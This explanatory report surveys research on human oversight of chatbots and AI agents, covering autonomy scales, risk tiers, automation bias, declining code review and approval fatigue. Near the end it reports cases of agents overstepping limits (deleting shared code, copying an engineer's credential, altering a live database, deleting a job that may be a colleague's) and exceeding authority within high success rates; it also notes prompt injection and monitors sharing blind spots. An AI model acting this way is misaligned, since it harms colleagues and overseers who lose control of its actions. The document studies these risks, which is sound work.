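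The hospital gave both agents the same permission, but five unapproved changes reached patients with one agent and one with the other. Although the rule sets autonomy separately from capability, when an agent applies the rule itself, its actual autonomy depends partly on how well it judges its own cases. Morris and colleagues treat knowing when to ask for help as an ability that developers should test, and they think their higher levels of autonomy may work well only in systems that have it.

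The agent may also fail to request approval when a doctor's review is most needed, because if it has wrongly concluded that a cancellation is routine, it has no reason to ask. Meincke and Terwiesch suggest having a second chatbot monitor the first and call a person when necessary. This helps if the two make different mistakes. Ghanem (2026) warns in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that models trained on similar material tend to share blind spots, and cites a study in which nine models from several companies made broadly the same errors in computer code.

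It is safer to fix the list of actions that need approval and enforce it outside the model. In Feng and colleagues' level 4 example, the user names such actions before work begins. But a list covers only actions that someone foresaw. If the hospital blocks unapproved cancellations but lets the agent send messages, the agent could ask a pharmacist to withhold the drug, and the patient would still miss his dose.

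### What differs from older automation

The designers of an autopilot can list its functions, test each one and tell pilots when to switch it off. A general chatbot has no such list, and Morris and colleagues consider it impossible to list every task that a sufficiently general system could do. They therefore recommend tests to which people keep adding new tasks. Error rates also differ between cases, as they did in the rent office, so a chatbot that does well on a test may do much worse on a particular doctor's questions.

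A chatbot's wrong answers are also harder to recognize, because it can phrase a false statement as smoothly as a true one. Older automation could mislead people too, like the autopilot that hid a failing engine, but many of its failures were obvious, such as a disconnection or a blank display. Meincke and Terwiesch cite Air Canada's chatbot, which offered a bereaved customer a discount that the airline's rules did not allow. The customer had no reason to find the answer odd, because many airlines offer such discounts.

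Designers have no complete list of the ways agents can fail, so it is difficult to train people for those failures in advance. Steps that are harmless separately can do harm in combination, and the same request may produce different actions on different days. An outsider can also hide instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, and the agent may follow them as though they came from its user.

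One product can work at several stages of automation within an hour. A doctor might ask it for a potassium result, then ask why the result is high, and then ask what to do. If the product can also change prescriptions, a request to "sort this out" might produce a plan or a cancelled drug. Pilots also change automation modes, but they do so with a switch and can read the current mode on a display. With a chatbot or an agent, a few words can change how the work is divided between user and machine, and the screen may not show the change.

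Lassiter and Bent report a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. Some also hesitated to give it instructions because they did not know how much it would do in response.

### How risk frameworks use the levels

Organizations have begun to use these scales in their risk assessments. Under ARC, an organization assigns its agent one of Feng and colleagues' five levels. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, levels 3 and 4 as medium, and level 5 as high. The organization also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on up to twelve other points, including the sensitivity of its data, how many people an error could affect, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Autonomy level 5 or a single score of 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier. Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that averaging the scores could not hide a serious danger.

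This scoring is cautious, but it can put systems that advise and systems that act in the same tier. Patient records are regulated data, which score 3, so a chatbot that only summarizes them lands in the same tier as an agent that cancels prescriptions unsupervised. If a hospital added an approval step to the agent, the agent's tier would not drop, although the step might prevent a lot of harm.

Ghanem sets a maximum level of autonomy for each action instead of for each system. His scale adapts the last two of Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages to software security. It runs from manual work, through advice and approval of each action, to "bounded autonomy", in which the machine acts alone within limits a person set beforehand, and finally to full autonomy. The maximum depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether people can reverse the action and have time to review it, whether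 an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the outcome. Under these rules, an agent may sort security alerts with full autonomy and block a suspicious connection for a limited time within preset limits, but it needs approval before testing an attack on a live system.

The same approach would suit the doctor's agent. Cancelling a heart drug can do serious harm, and a doctor usually has time to review the decision, so the agent would need approval. A repeat blood test does little harm and is easy to call off, so the agent could order one within preset limits. The hospital would have to classify many actions and keep the list up to date, which takes more work than choosing one level for the whole agent.

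Any such classification can go out of date when the agent changes. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and working environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of them changed. A chatbot that gained access to the prescription system, for example, would need a new assessment before it could cancel a drug.

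## Benefits and costs when a chatbot advises

A chatbot that cannot issue a refund or cancel a prescription can still change what its user does. Researchers have measured this effect in customer service, consulting, law and medicine, mostly with models that are now outdated. Results from those models are a better guide to how people treat a chatbot's advice than to how often current chatbots are right.

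### Customer service

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers for a company that sells business software. The company gave workers an AI assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not yet. The assistant read each customer chat and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore. It ran on GPT-3, a model from 2020 that is far weaker than current ones.

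Workers with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average, and the less skilled and less experienced resolved 30 percent more. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The most skilled workers got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at outages, when the suggestions stopped unexpectedly. Workers still did better than before they had the assistant, particularly if they had followed its suggestions closely. In many automation experiments, by contrast, people perform poorly when they return to manual work. One likely reason for the difference is that new workers could learn from the assistant, whereas a pilot who switches on an autopilot already knows how to fly. The workers also stayed responsible for every conversation,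 so they kept practicing.

A larger experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba found smaller gains. In early 2024, the company randomly assigned 5,940 support workers with less than a year in the job to work with or without an AI assistant for four weeks (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Action*). At the start of each chat, the assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. It used Alibaba's Qwen models from 2023, which are also out of date.

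Access to the assistant cut the time to identify the problem by 8.2 percent, or about three seconds. It shortened the whole chat by 1.1 percent, or about six seconds out of nearly eight minutes. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, about 38 percent, did not change. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant did not give workers any new authority to solve problems, so it could improve the conversation without leading to better solutions.

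These averages are low partly because workers used a suggestion in only 21.5 percent of chats. The researchers estimate that using a suggestion in every chat would cut identification time by 32 percent and raise ratings by 0.18 points. The effects also differed greatly between workers, whom the researchers divided into fifths by their earlier ratings.

| Workers' earlier ratings | Change in rating with access | Change in chat length with access |
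|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.81 | −5.9% |
| Second fifth | +0.19 | No significant change |
| Middle fifth | +0.08 | −2.3% |
| Fourth fifth | No significant change | No significant change |
| Highest fifth | −0.28 | No significant change |

Customers of the best workers also came back slightly more often, by 0.9 percentage points. These workers used the assistant least, so they probably did not follow bad suggestions blindly. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the workers' routine. Workers handled two or three chats at once, and when the best ones used the assistant, they seem to have spent longer in other chats and replied more slowly.

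Some of the pattern may be chance, because more ordinary ratings tend to follow unusually high or low ones. Comparing workers with and without the assistant removes this effect only if the analysis adjusts for it separately in each fifth, and no such adjustment appears in the paper's formulas. The direction of the result is still plausible, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a small loss of quality among the best workers.

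### Consultants, lawyers and office workers

The gains depend on whether the model can do the task. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, review an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) in which management consultants used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. When the work suited the model, consultants who used it completed 12.2 percent more tasks and worked 25.1 percent faster than those who did not. On a task just beyond the model's ability, they were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than consultants without it. A better model would be able to do more tasks, but users would still have to know which ones.

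*From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes a study of legal work done with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from 2024, and with Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources. Both tools improved the overall quality of the work on most of the tasks.

Savings across whole jobs have been much smaller. The same paper cites a 2024 study of eleven occupations in Denmark, in which chatbot users reported saving an average of 2.8 percent of their working hours, or about 67 minutes in a 40-hour week. Margondai and colleagues cite Danish payroll data on 25,000 workers, which showed no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after chatbots arrived. A chatbot can greatly speed up one task but save little time overall if that task is a small part of the job.

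### When the model does better without the doctor

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial, published by Goh and colleagues in 2024, in which 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases. Each doctor had an hour for up to six cases, and half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The researchers scored both the doctors' reasoning and their final diagnoses.

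| Who diagnosed the cases | Median score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without GPT-4 | 74% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The difference between the two groups of doctors was not significant. Doctors with GPT-4 took slightly less time per case (519 seconds against 565), but that difference was not significant either.

The doctors could have scored much higher by copying good answers from the model. A doctor may have rejected a correct diagnosis from the model, or she may never have received one because she asked a narrow question, left out an important symptom, or got a poor reply. The scores don't show which happened, but the chat records could, because they would show whether the model gave her the right diagnosis.

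The two problems need different remedies. A doctor who asks narrow questions might benefit from software that passes the whole case to the model, while a doctor who rejects good answers needs a better sense of when the model is right.

The model's score of 92 percent also overstates how well it would do in a clinic, because someone had already chosen the facts in the written cases. A real patient may not mention the symptom that matters. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which doctors received information in stages and GPT-4 modestly improved their performance. So GPT-4 could help doctors in some settings, but it is too old to show how much a current model would help.

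### Deliberately wrong advice

*Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial of what doctors do when a chatbot is wrong. The trial ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025 with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI answers critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a now outdated model from 2024. One group saw the original recommendations, while the other saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

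NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of the doctors in both groups consulted the recommendations. The doctors who received flawed advice scored significantly lower. Patel, who writes a newsletter on medical AI, gives the averages as 73.3 percent with flawed advice and 84.9 percent without it. He calls this a drop of 14 percentage points, although the averages differ by 11.6. The larger figure may come from a statistical adjustment.

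The average probably understates the effect of each error, because the group given flawed advice still received sound advice on three of its six cases. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 23 points.

The trial had no group working without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Part of the gap may come from the good advice the comparison group received. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a different study that found evidence of actual harm. In that simulation with 223 health professionals, correct AI advice made an accurate decision much more likely, but wrong advice lowered accuracy below the level people reached without help.

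Experience only partly protects people against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, so the results do not depend on the age of a model, but real software might make errors that are easier or harder to spot.

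### How people respond to errors they can see

People may rely on a chatbot less once they know it makes mistakes. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 American adults in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Each participant saw ten requests for a diagram and the diagrams an AI tool produced. One, three or five of the diagrams were wrong, and the errors were in either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones.

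Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think using the tool is worth.

| Errors in ten examples | Average bid | Value of the chance if the tool keeps the same error rate |
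|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People who saw more errors bid less, but their bids fell by only 6 cents, while the value in the last column fell by 20 cents. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own requests and may have doubted they could do it well. Still, they seem to have adjusted their bids too little, and the gap between bids and value was largest for the most reliable tool.

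The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy tasks and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, which is not a significant difference. Anthis and colleagues had expected easy errors to put people off more, because a tool that fails at something simple seems unpredictable. The errors were deliberate, so this result also depends little on which model the tool used. The experiment measured willingness to use the tool, not whether people would notice its next mistake.

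People may pay less attention when a tool rarely fails. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI read job applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

### Whether two beat the better one

Comparing a person who has a chatbot with a person who doesn't shows whether the chatbot helps the person. To learn whether the person also helps the chatbot, researchers have to compare the pair with whichever of the two does better alone.

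In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments that allowed this comparison. Margondai and colleagues give the averages in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Pair against the better of the two, when the person was better | +0.46 |
| Pair against the better of the two, when the AI was better | −0.54 |

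In experiments, people usually did better with AI than without it, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Most of the experiments predate current language models, and many used simple software that sorted cases into categories. The results also varied enormously, so the averages do not predict how a doctor would do with a current chatbot.

A simple calculation shows why a person can make a good AI worse. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. The person replaces a share *w* of its wrong answers with right ones, and a share *r* of its right answers with wrong ones. The pair beats the AI alone only if

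$$(1-a)\,w > a\,r$$

If a doctor changes 5 percent of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, she has to correct the following share of its wrong answers to be as accurate as the AI alone.

| AI's accuracy | Share of wrong answers the doctor has to correct |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 98% | Impossible, even if she corrects them all |

As the AI improves, a doctor has fewer of its errors to correct and more right answers that she might wrongly override. She can still help if she overrides it only when she has strong evidence, such as a symptom the AI was not given. A hospital may also have good reasons beyond average accuracy to keep a doctor in charge, particularly if her errors do less harm than the AI's.

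Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI pairs did better at creating things than at deciding between options. One likely reason is that it is hard to combine two contributions in a decision. If the doctor thinks a patient has pneumonia and the chatbot suggests a blood clot in the lung, she generally has to choose which to treat first. The work of writing a letter to the patient is easier to divide. The chatbot can write a clear draft, and the doctor can add what she knows about the patient's family and correct one sentence without discarding the rest.

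The advantage depends on the content of the letter. If the letter includes the number of tablets to take, it contains a decision, and a wrong dose is just as dangerous when the letter is well written.

### From writing to checking

Margondai and colleagues cite Simkute and colleagues (2024), who argue that generative AI shifts work from producing something to evaluating what a machine has produced, the same pattern Bainbridge described in factories. For example, a person who used to write letters may now correct a chatbot's drafts. She needs to know what a good letter looks like and be able to tell whether a draft meets that standard. Her ability to judge drafts may fade if she no longer writes anything herself.

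A chatbot's fluent prose makes its answers harder to check. Endsley explains in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that people normally judge information by its source, its age and whether other information conflicts with it. A chatbot may merge good and bad sources into one confidently worded answer that gives readers none of these cues. She cites a test in which an early version of ChatGPT repeated false claims on 80 of 100 topics known for misinformation, though that rate is weak evidence of how current models perform. Endsley recommends that systems show their sources and how reliable each piece of information is.

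Whether checking is worthwhile depends partly on time. Let *T* be the time the work takes by hand, *t* the time to request a draft, *k* the time to check it, and *q* the share of drafts that the person has to redo from scratch. Using the chatbot saves time only if

$$t + k + qT < T$$

Suppose a doctor takes 20 minutes to write a letter and 2 minutes to request a draft from a chatbot, and has to rewrite a quarter of the drafts from scratch. The chatbot saves her time on average if she can check a draft in less than 13 minutes. Reading for tone and clarity might take 4 minutes, for an average total of 11 minutes per letter. Comparing every date and dose with the patient's record might take 15 minutes, for an average total of 22, which is slower than writing the letter herself.

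The doctor can make the chatbot seem faster by checking its answers less, which saves the most time when a proper check is slow. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. In a survey of 319 office and professional workers by Lee and colleagues (2025), which Margondai and colleagues cite, people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. The survey cannot show which caused the other.

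People checking a draft also tend to notice what is wrong with it but not what is missing. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) examines this problem in safety engineering, where people list the ways a machine could hurt someone. Suppose an AI lists the hazards of a robot that cares for old people at home. An engineer can check each item about collisions and mechanical faults and feel that she is making progress, but nothing on the list prompts her to consider how someone with dementia might misunderstand the robot. Siddique estimates, from judgment rather than measurement, that reviewers spend 60 to 70 percent of their effort checking what the AI found.

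In an invented example, an engineer working alone finds 70 percent of the hazards and an AI finds 60 percent. If she starts from the AI's list, she has to find at least a quarter of the hazards it missed to match her unaided work (60% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%). If she has time to find only 10 percent of them, the final list covers 64 percent. That list may take half the time and look more polished, but it is less complete than the one she would have written alone.

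### Evidence or a verdict

Designers can try to preserve people's judgment by having software show evidence and let people draw the conclusion. *The fine line between automation and augmentation in website usability evaluation* (Esposito, Desolda and Lanzilotti, 2024) compared this approach with having the software draw the conclusion, using a tool that finds confusing parts of websites. The tool, which was not a chatbot, estimated visitors' emotions from their mouse and keyboard use, on the assumption that bad design causes negative emotions.

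The researchers randomly assigned 99 computer science students to one of three displays and asked them to find problems on two Italian public websites:

- The verdict display listed the parts of each page that probably had problems.
- The evidence display colored the page to show where visitors had felt each emotion, and the student had to decide what was wrong.
- The mixed display added boxes around the likely problems to the colored page.

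| Average result | Verdict | Evidence | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problems found among those the display pointed to | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Other real problems found | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Error in judging severity (lower is better) | 0.60 | 1.30 | 1.17 |

Students with the evidence or mixed display found significantly more of the problems it pointed to. But almost all the extra problems were minor, and students with the verdict display judged severity better. The researchers also planted one false problem, and the display did not significantly affect how many students accepted it.

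Esposito and colleagues also report that the verdict display caused more omissions, meaning problems that students overlooked because the display did not show them. The figures do not support this. Adding the problems students found outside the display to those they overlooked shows that the verdict display left out 30 of the 46 known problems, while each of the others left out 25. Those five extra problems account for the whole difference in omissions. Students found about 9 percent of the roughly 16 problems the verdict display pointed to and 11 percent of the roughly 21 that each of the others pointed to, so the advantage of showing evidence was probably smaller than it first appears.

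The experiment justifies testing evidence displays but not assuming that they work better. Someone who needs to find only the most serious problems might prefer the list.

Adding an explanation to a chatbot's answer may not help because, as Holmberg and colleagues warned, people still start from the answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A doctor who reads "pneumonia, because of the fever and cough" may notice the fever and cough but miss the swollen leg that points to a blood clot.

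Changing the order of work avoids this without hiding the AI's conclusion. Siddique suggests that the engineer first write her own list of hazards and then ask the AI what she has missed. Her first list cannot be biased toward the AI's, although she may later lose confidence in a hazard the AI does not mention. The engineer and the AI could also work separately and then combine their lists. In the invented example, they would together find up to 88 percent of the hazards if their omissions were unrelated, and fewer if they tended to miss the same ones.

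Under either arrangement, the engineer still has to spend time making her own list. An office that bought a chatbot to write faster may not want to use it this way for routine letters, but the extra time is easier to justify when a missed hazard could injure someone.

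## Benefits and costs when an AI agent acts

A user can reject a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent may already have acted by the time anyone looks. The best evidence on what people gain and lose by letting agents act comes from software development, where agents are widely used and every change leaves a record.

A commit is a small saved change to the code. A pull request is a request for colleagues to review a set of commits. If they agree, someone merges the commits, which means adding them to the main code. A release is a finished version that users can install.

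### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for the coding tools and didn't limit their use, so the results are probably close to the best an organization could expect.

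In early 2025 the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 that had risen to 44.3, and about 90 percent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

Not all of that increase came from AI. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI, and compared this with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Two other methods, which average over early and late months of use, gave gains of about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual threshold. The researchers think these methods understate the gain because it grows with use. AI probably raised output, but by an uncertain amount.

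He and colleagues found little sign that developers met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole. The growth in size is weak evidence, though, because coding agents tend to write longer code than people do. The timing is more convincing, because output barely changed when the officer announced the goal, and each developer's output rose only after they began using AI.

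The gain also cost money. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

Measured quality did not fall sharply. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. Developers merged 85 percent of pull requests, down from 91 percent. He and colleagues describe this as essentially flat, although the unmerged share rose from 9 to 15 percent. These measures would not detect faults that nobody has found yet, or code that works now but will be hard to change later.

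### Why the gain shrinks before release

A pull request is still some way from a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at several stages of development for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. They compared each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because a comparison developer from the same year might have been using AI privately.

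The table gives the changes 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted each kind of tool. The last column adds the three effects together.

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
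| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated | 1.3 times |

The headline comparison of 180 percent more commits with 30 percent more releases slightly overstates the gap, because only the commit figure includes agents working alone. Without those agents, the increase in commits is about 145 percent, which is still much larger than the increase in releases.

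Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the steps that people still do. An agent can write a feature overnight, but someone has to decide whether customers want it, review the code, test it with the rest of the product and prepare the release. If those steps take as long as before, the agent's finished work piles up waiting for them.

The economists describe this with a formula in which AI output and human effort combine at each step. A simplified version for one step, with equal weights chosen for illustration, is

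$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

*X* is the amount of incoming code, *H* is the human effort available to turn it into something finished, and *Y* is the finished output. All three start at 1. The exponent of −3 corresponds to their estimate of 0.25 for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, multiplying it by 2.8 raises output by 24 percent, and an unlimited supply would raise output by only 26 percent. Doubling both the code and the human effort doubles the output.

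Demirer and colleagues fitted the 0.25 to the shrinkage they had measured, so the formula describes the pattern but does not prove that human steps cause it. Other causes may contribute. Longer code inflates the top row of the table without adding anything useful. Releases also lag behind coding, and the effect on them was still growing during the study, so the final effect may be larger than the one measured.

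Adding people at one human step can move the shortage to the next. Gan and Gan give an example from ICLR, a large AI research conference. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by 59.8 percent and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make decisions, rose by only 31.9 percent, so each had to handle more papers.

Even released software may not benefit anyone. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps in four app marketplaces had generally risen since mid-2025, while total use of new apps in their first three months had not. A growing share of new apps reached hardly any users. The new apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

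The two studies are easier to reconcile than they appear from their headline numbers. He and colleagues counted pull requests, a measure in the middle of the table, where Demirer and colleagues also found large gains. He and colleagues did not measure releases, so the company could have doubled its pull requests while releasing only slightly more software to customers.

The studies do differ on why the gain grows over time. He and colleagues found that it rose with each developer's accumulated use, but could not separate the effect of practice from that of improvements in the models. Demirer and colleagues think better models are the more likely explanation. Among developers who took up Claude Code soon after its launch, the gain declined, leveled off, and then rose sharply when Anthropic released a stronger model. The answer matters to a company deciding whether to invest in training or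 wait for the next model.

In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article for MIT's business school, Demirer suggests smaller teams and more people at the end of the process to merge, release and maintain software. This makes sense if human steps are the main obstacle, but it would help less if the extra software has no users.

### What happened to review

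At the company that set out to double its output, pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

He and colleagues report that the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The number of pull requests also grew, with about 310 in April 2026 for every 100 before, so the table converts the percentages into counts to show what people did differently.

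| Human review | Out of 100 before | Out of 310 in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 155 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

(The last column adds up to slightly more than 310 because the published shares are approximate.)

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, so they had not given up on careful review. But the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold, and the number that someone approved without comment tripled. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the pull request carefully and found no problem, or may not have read it at all, and we can't tell which from the records.

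*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations' open-source AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the paper weighted the results by contributor. That suggests that a few very productive people account for most of the gap.

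The paper also tracks "fleet operators", a name that suggests developers who run many agents at once. The review rate for their work fell from about 50 percent in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30 percent. Because their work was already reviewed less than other contributors' work, this drop is better evidence of a change than the difference between them and everyone else.

Developers disagree about whether less human review is a problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes some who see human review as the obstacle to AI's promised gains and others who want a person to remain accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM takes the first view to its extreme and tells its agents that humans must not review code.

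Automated review is the obvious replacement, and it has the advantage of never getting tired. Its weakness is the shared blind spots that Ghanem warns about. He expresses the chance that a flaw gets past both author and reviewer as

$$P(\text{flaw escapes}) = \bar{b}\,\bar{t} + \mathrm{Cov}(b, t)$$

where *b* is the chance that the author puts a flaw into a given piece of work, *t* is the chance that the reviewer misses it, and the bars mark averages. The covariance is positive when the work that is hard for the author is also hard for the reviewer.

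Suppose 90 percent of changes are easy and 10 percent are hard. The author makes a flaw in 5 percent of easy changes and 55 percent of hard ones, which averages 10 percent. The reviewer misses 10 percent of flaws in easy changes and 60 percent in hard ones, which averages 15 percent across all changes. Flaws then escape in about 38 of every 1,000 changes, compared with 15 if the reviewer's misses were unrelated to the author's flaws. The rate is higher because most flaws are in hard changes, where the reviewer is more likely to miss them.

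A company can measure how much its AI reviewer shares the AI author's blind spots by comparing how often the reviewer misses the author's real flaws with how often it misses independently planted ones. In the example, the rates are 37.5 and 15 percent. Ghanem hypothesizes that models that write, defend and test the same software share failures across all three jobs, but nobody has yet measured the three together. Human reviewers can also share the author's blind spots, especially if they read the AI's explanation first.

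### Approving each step, or watching and interrupting

A user can review an agent's work after it finishes. The user can also supervise the agent while it works, either by approving each action beforehand or by letting it run and stopping it if something looks wrong.

By default, Claude Code requires the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of these requests, and that over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Long hours with the tool make inattention more likely, though a high acceptance rate alone does not prove it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

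Experienced users rely less on approval. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reports from Anthropic's data that new users automatically approve everything in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people who have had around 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise with experience, from about 5 to 9 percent of turns (a turn is the work the agent does between two user messages). Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead intervene when they see a problem.

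That is plausible, but other explanations fit the numbers. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which go wrong more often. People who have completed 750 sessions also differ from those who tried the tool and gave up. Anthropic warns that a doubling of its user base between January and mid-February 2026 may have changed the mix of sessions. The interruption rate also does not measure how many harmful actions users missed.

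Interviews suggest that many people who stop approving steps do not watch much either. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from one large technology company. The developers supervised agents in four ways:

- They set limits beforehand, for example by listing things the agent must never delete.
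- They worked out a plan with the agent and broke the task into small pieces.
- They watched the agent while it worked, though rarely, and usually with no more than a glance.
- They reviewed the result afterwards, which they discussed more than anything else.

The researchers suspect that developers seldom watched their agents because they gave them small tasks that finished quickly. If so, this habit may not suit agents that run for hours. Stopping an agent partway was also of limited use. One developer said that correcting it halfway did not get it back on track, so he had to stop it, rewrite his instructions and start again.

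The developers found it hard to review the code afterwards because they had not written it. Some read every line, at least for important systems. Others checked the agent's plan instead of its work, accepted code that passed its tests, skimmed, or trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Tests are the most defensible of the four because, unlike a plan, they can fail, but they check only what somebody thought to test. Trusting the agent on an unfamiliar subject is the riskiest, because the developer is least able to notice a mistake there.

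Whether approval or interruption works better depends largely on whether the user can undo the agent's actions. Suppose an agent acts every two seconds, and its user needs ten seconds to notice a mistake and press "stop". By then the agent has taken five more actions. If the mistake was deleting the only copy of a file, only approval beforehand could have saved it. But if the mistake is a poor design that the agent will spend the next half hour building, interrupting it after a minute prevents most of the wasted work, while a user approving each edit separately might never have noticed the problem.

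Approval becomes a formality when there are more requests than the user has time to judge. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to check properly, the user needs 100 minutes. A user with only 20 minutes has six seconds for each. Approval also becomes a formality when a request gives the user too little information to judge it, for example when it shows only a command they do not understand. The user then needs an explanation of what the command will change and whether the change can be undone, rather than more time.

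### Competent work that nobody authorized

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases where its agents went too far. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared code. In others, agents copied an engineer's access credential to an internal computer system and tried to alter a live database. Anthropic calls this behavior overeager, meaning that the agent understands what the user wants and works toward it but takes steps the user never agreed to.

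In one case, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job." The agent looked through the jobs running on a shared system, chose the one with the closest name, and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to a colleague.

These cases differ from the failures in most automation research, in which the machine stops working and a person has to take over, as a pilot does when the autopilot disconnects. When an agent deletes the wrong code, each command succeeds, so the user may not find out until a colleague notices that the code is missing.

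The user's own skill also offers less protection. A pilot who flies well by hand can recover when the autopilot disconnects, but a developer who could have tidied up the code by hand still cannot bring back a deleted file without a backup. A single command may take less than a second, so a person who is only watching has no chance to step in. The extent of the damage depends on whether the system blocks the action, whether it keeps a record, and whether someone can reverse the change.

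An agent's success rate can hide how often it exceeds its authority. Suppose an agent completes 950 of 1,000 tasks, five of them by using access that nobody gave it. Those five still count toward its 95 percent success rate. A more capable agent might complete 990 tasks, ten of them with unauthorized access, because it gets around obstacles that would have stopped the weaker one. An organization therefore has to measure separately how often an agent finishes the task and how often it stays within its authority.

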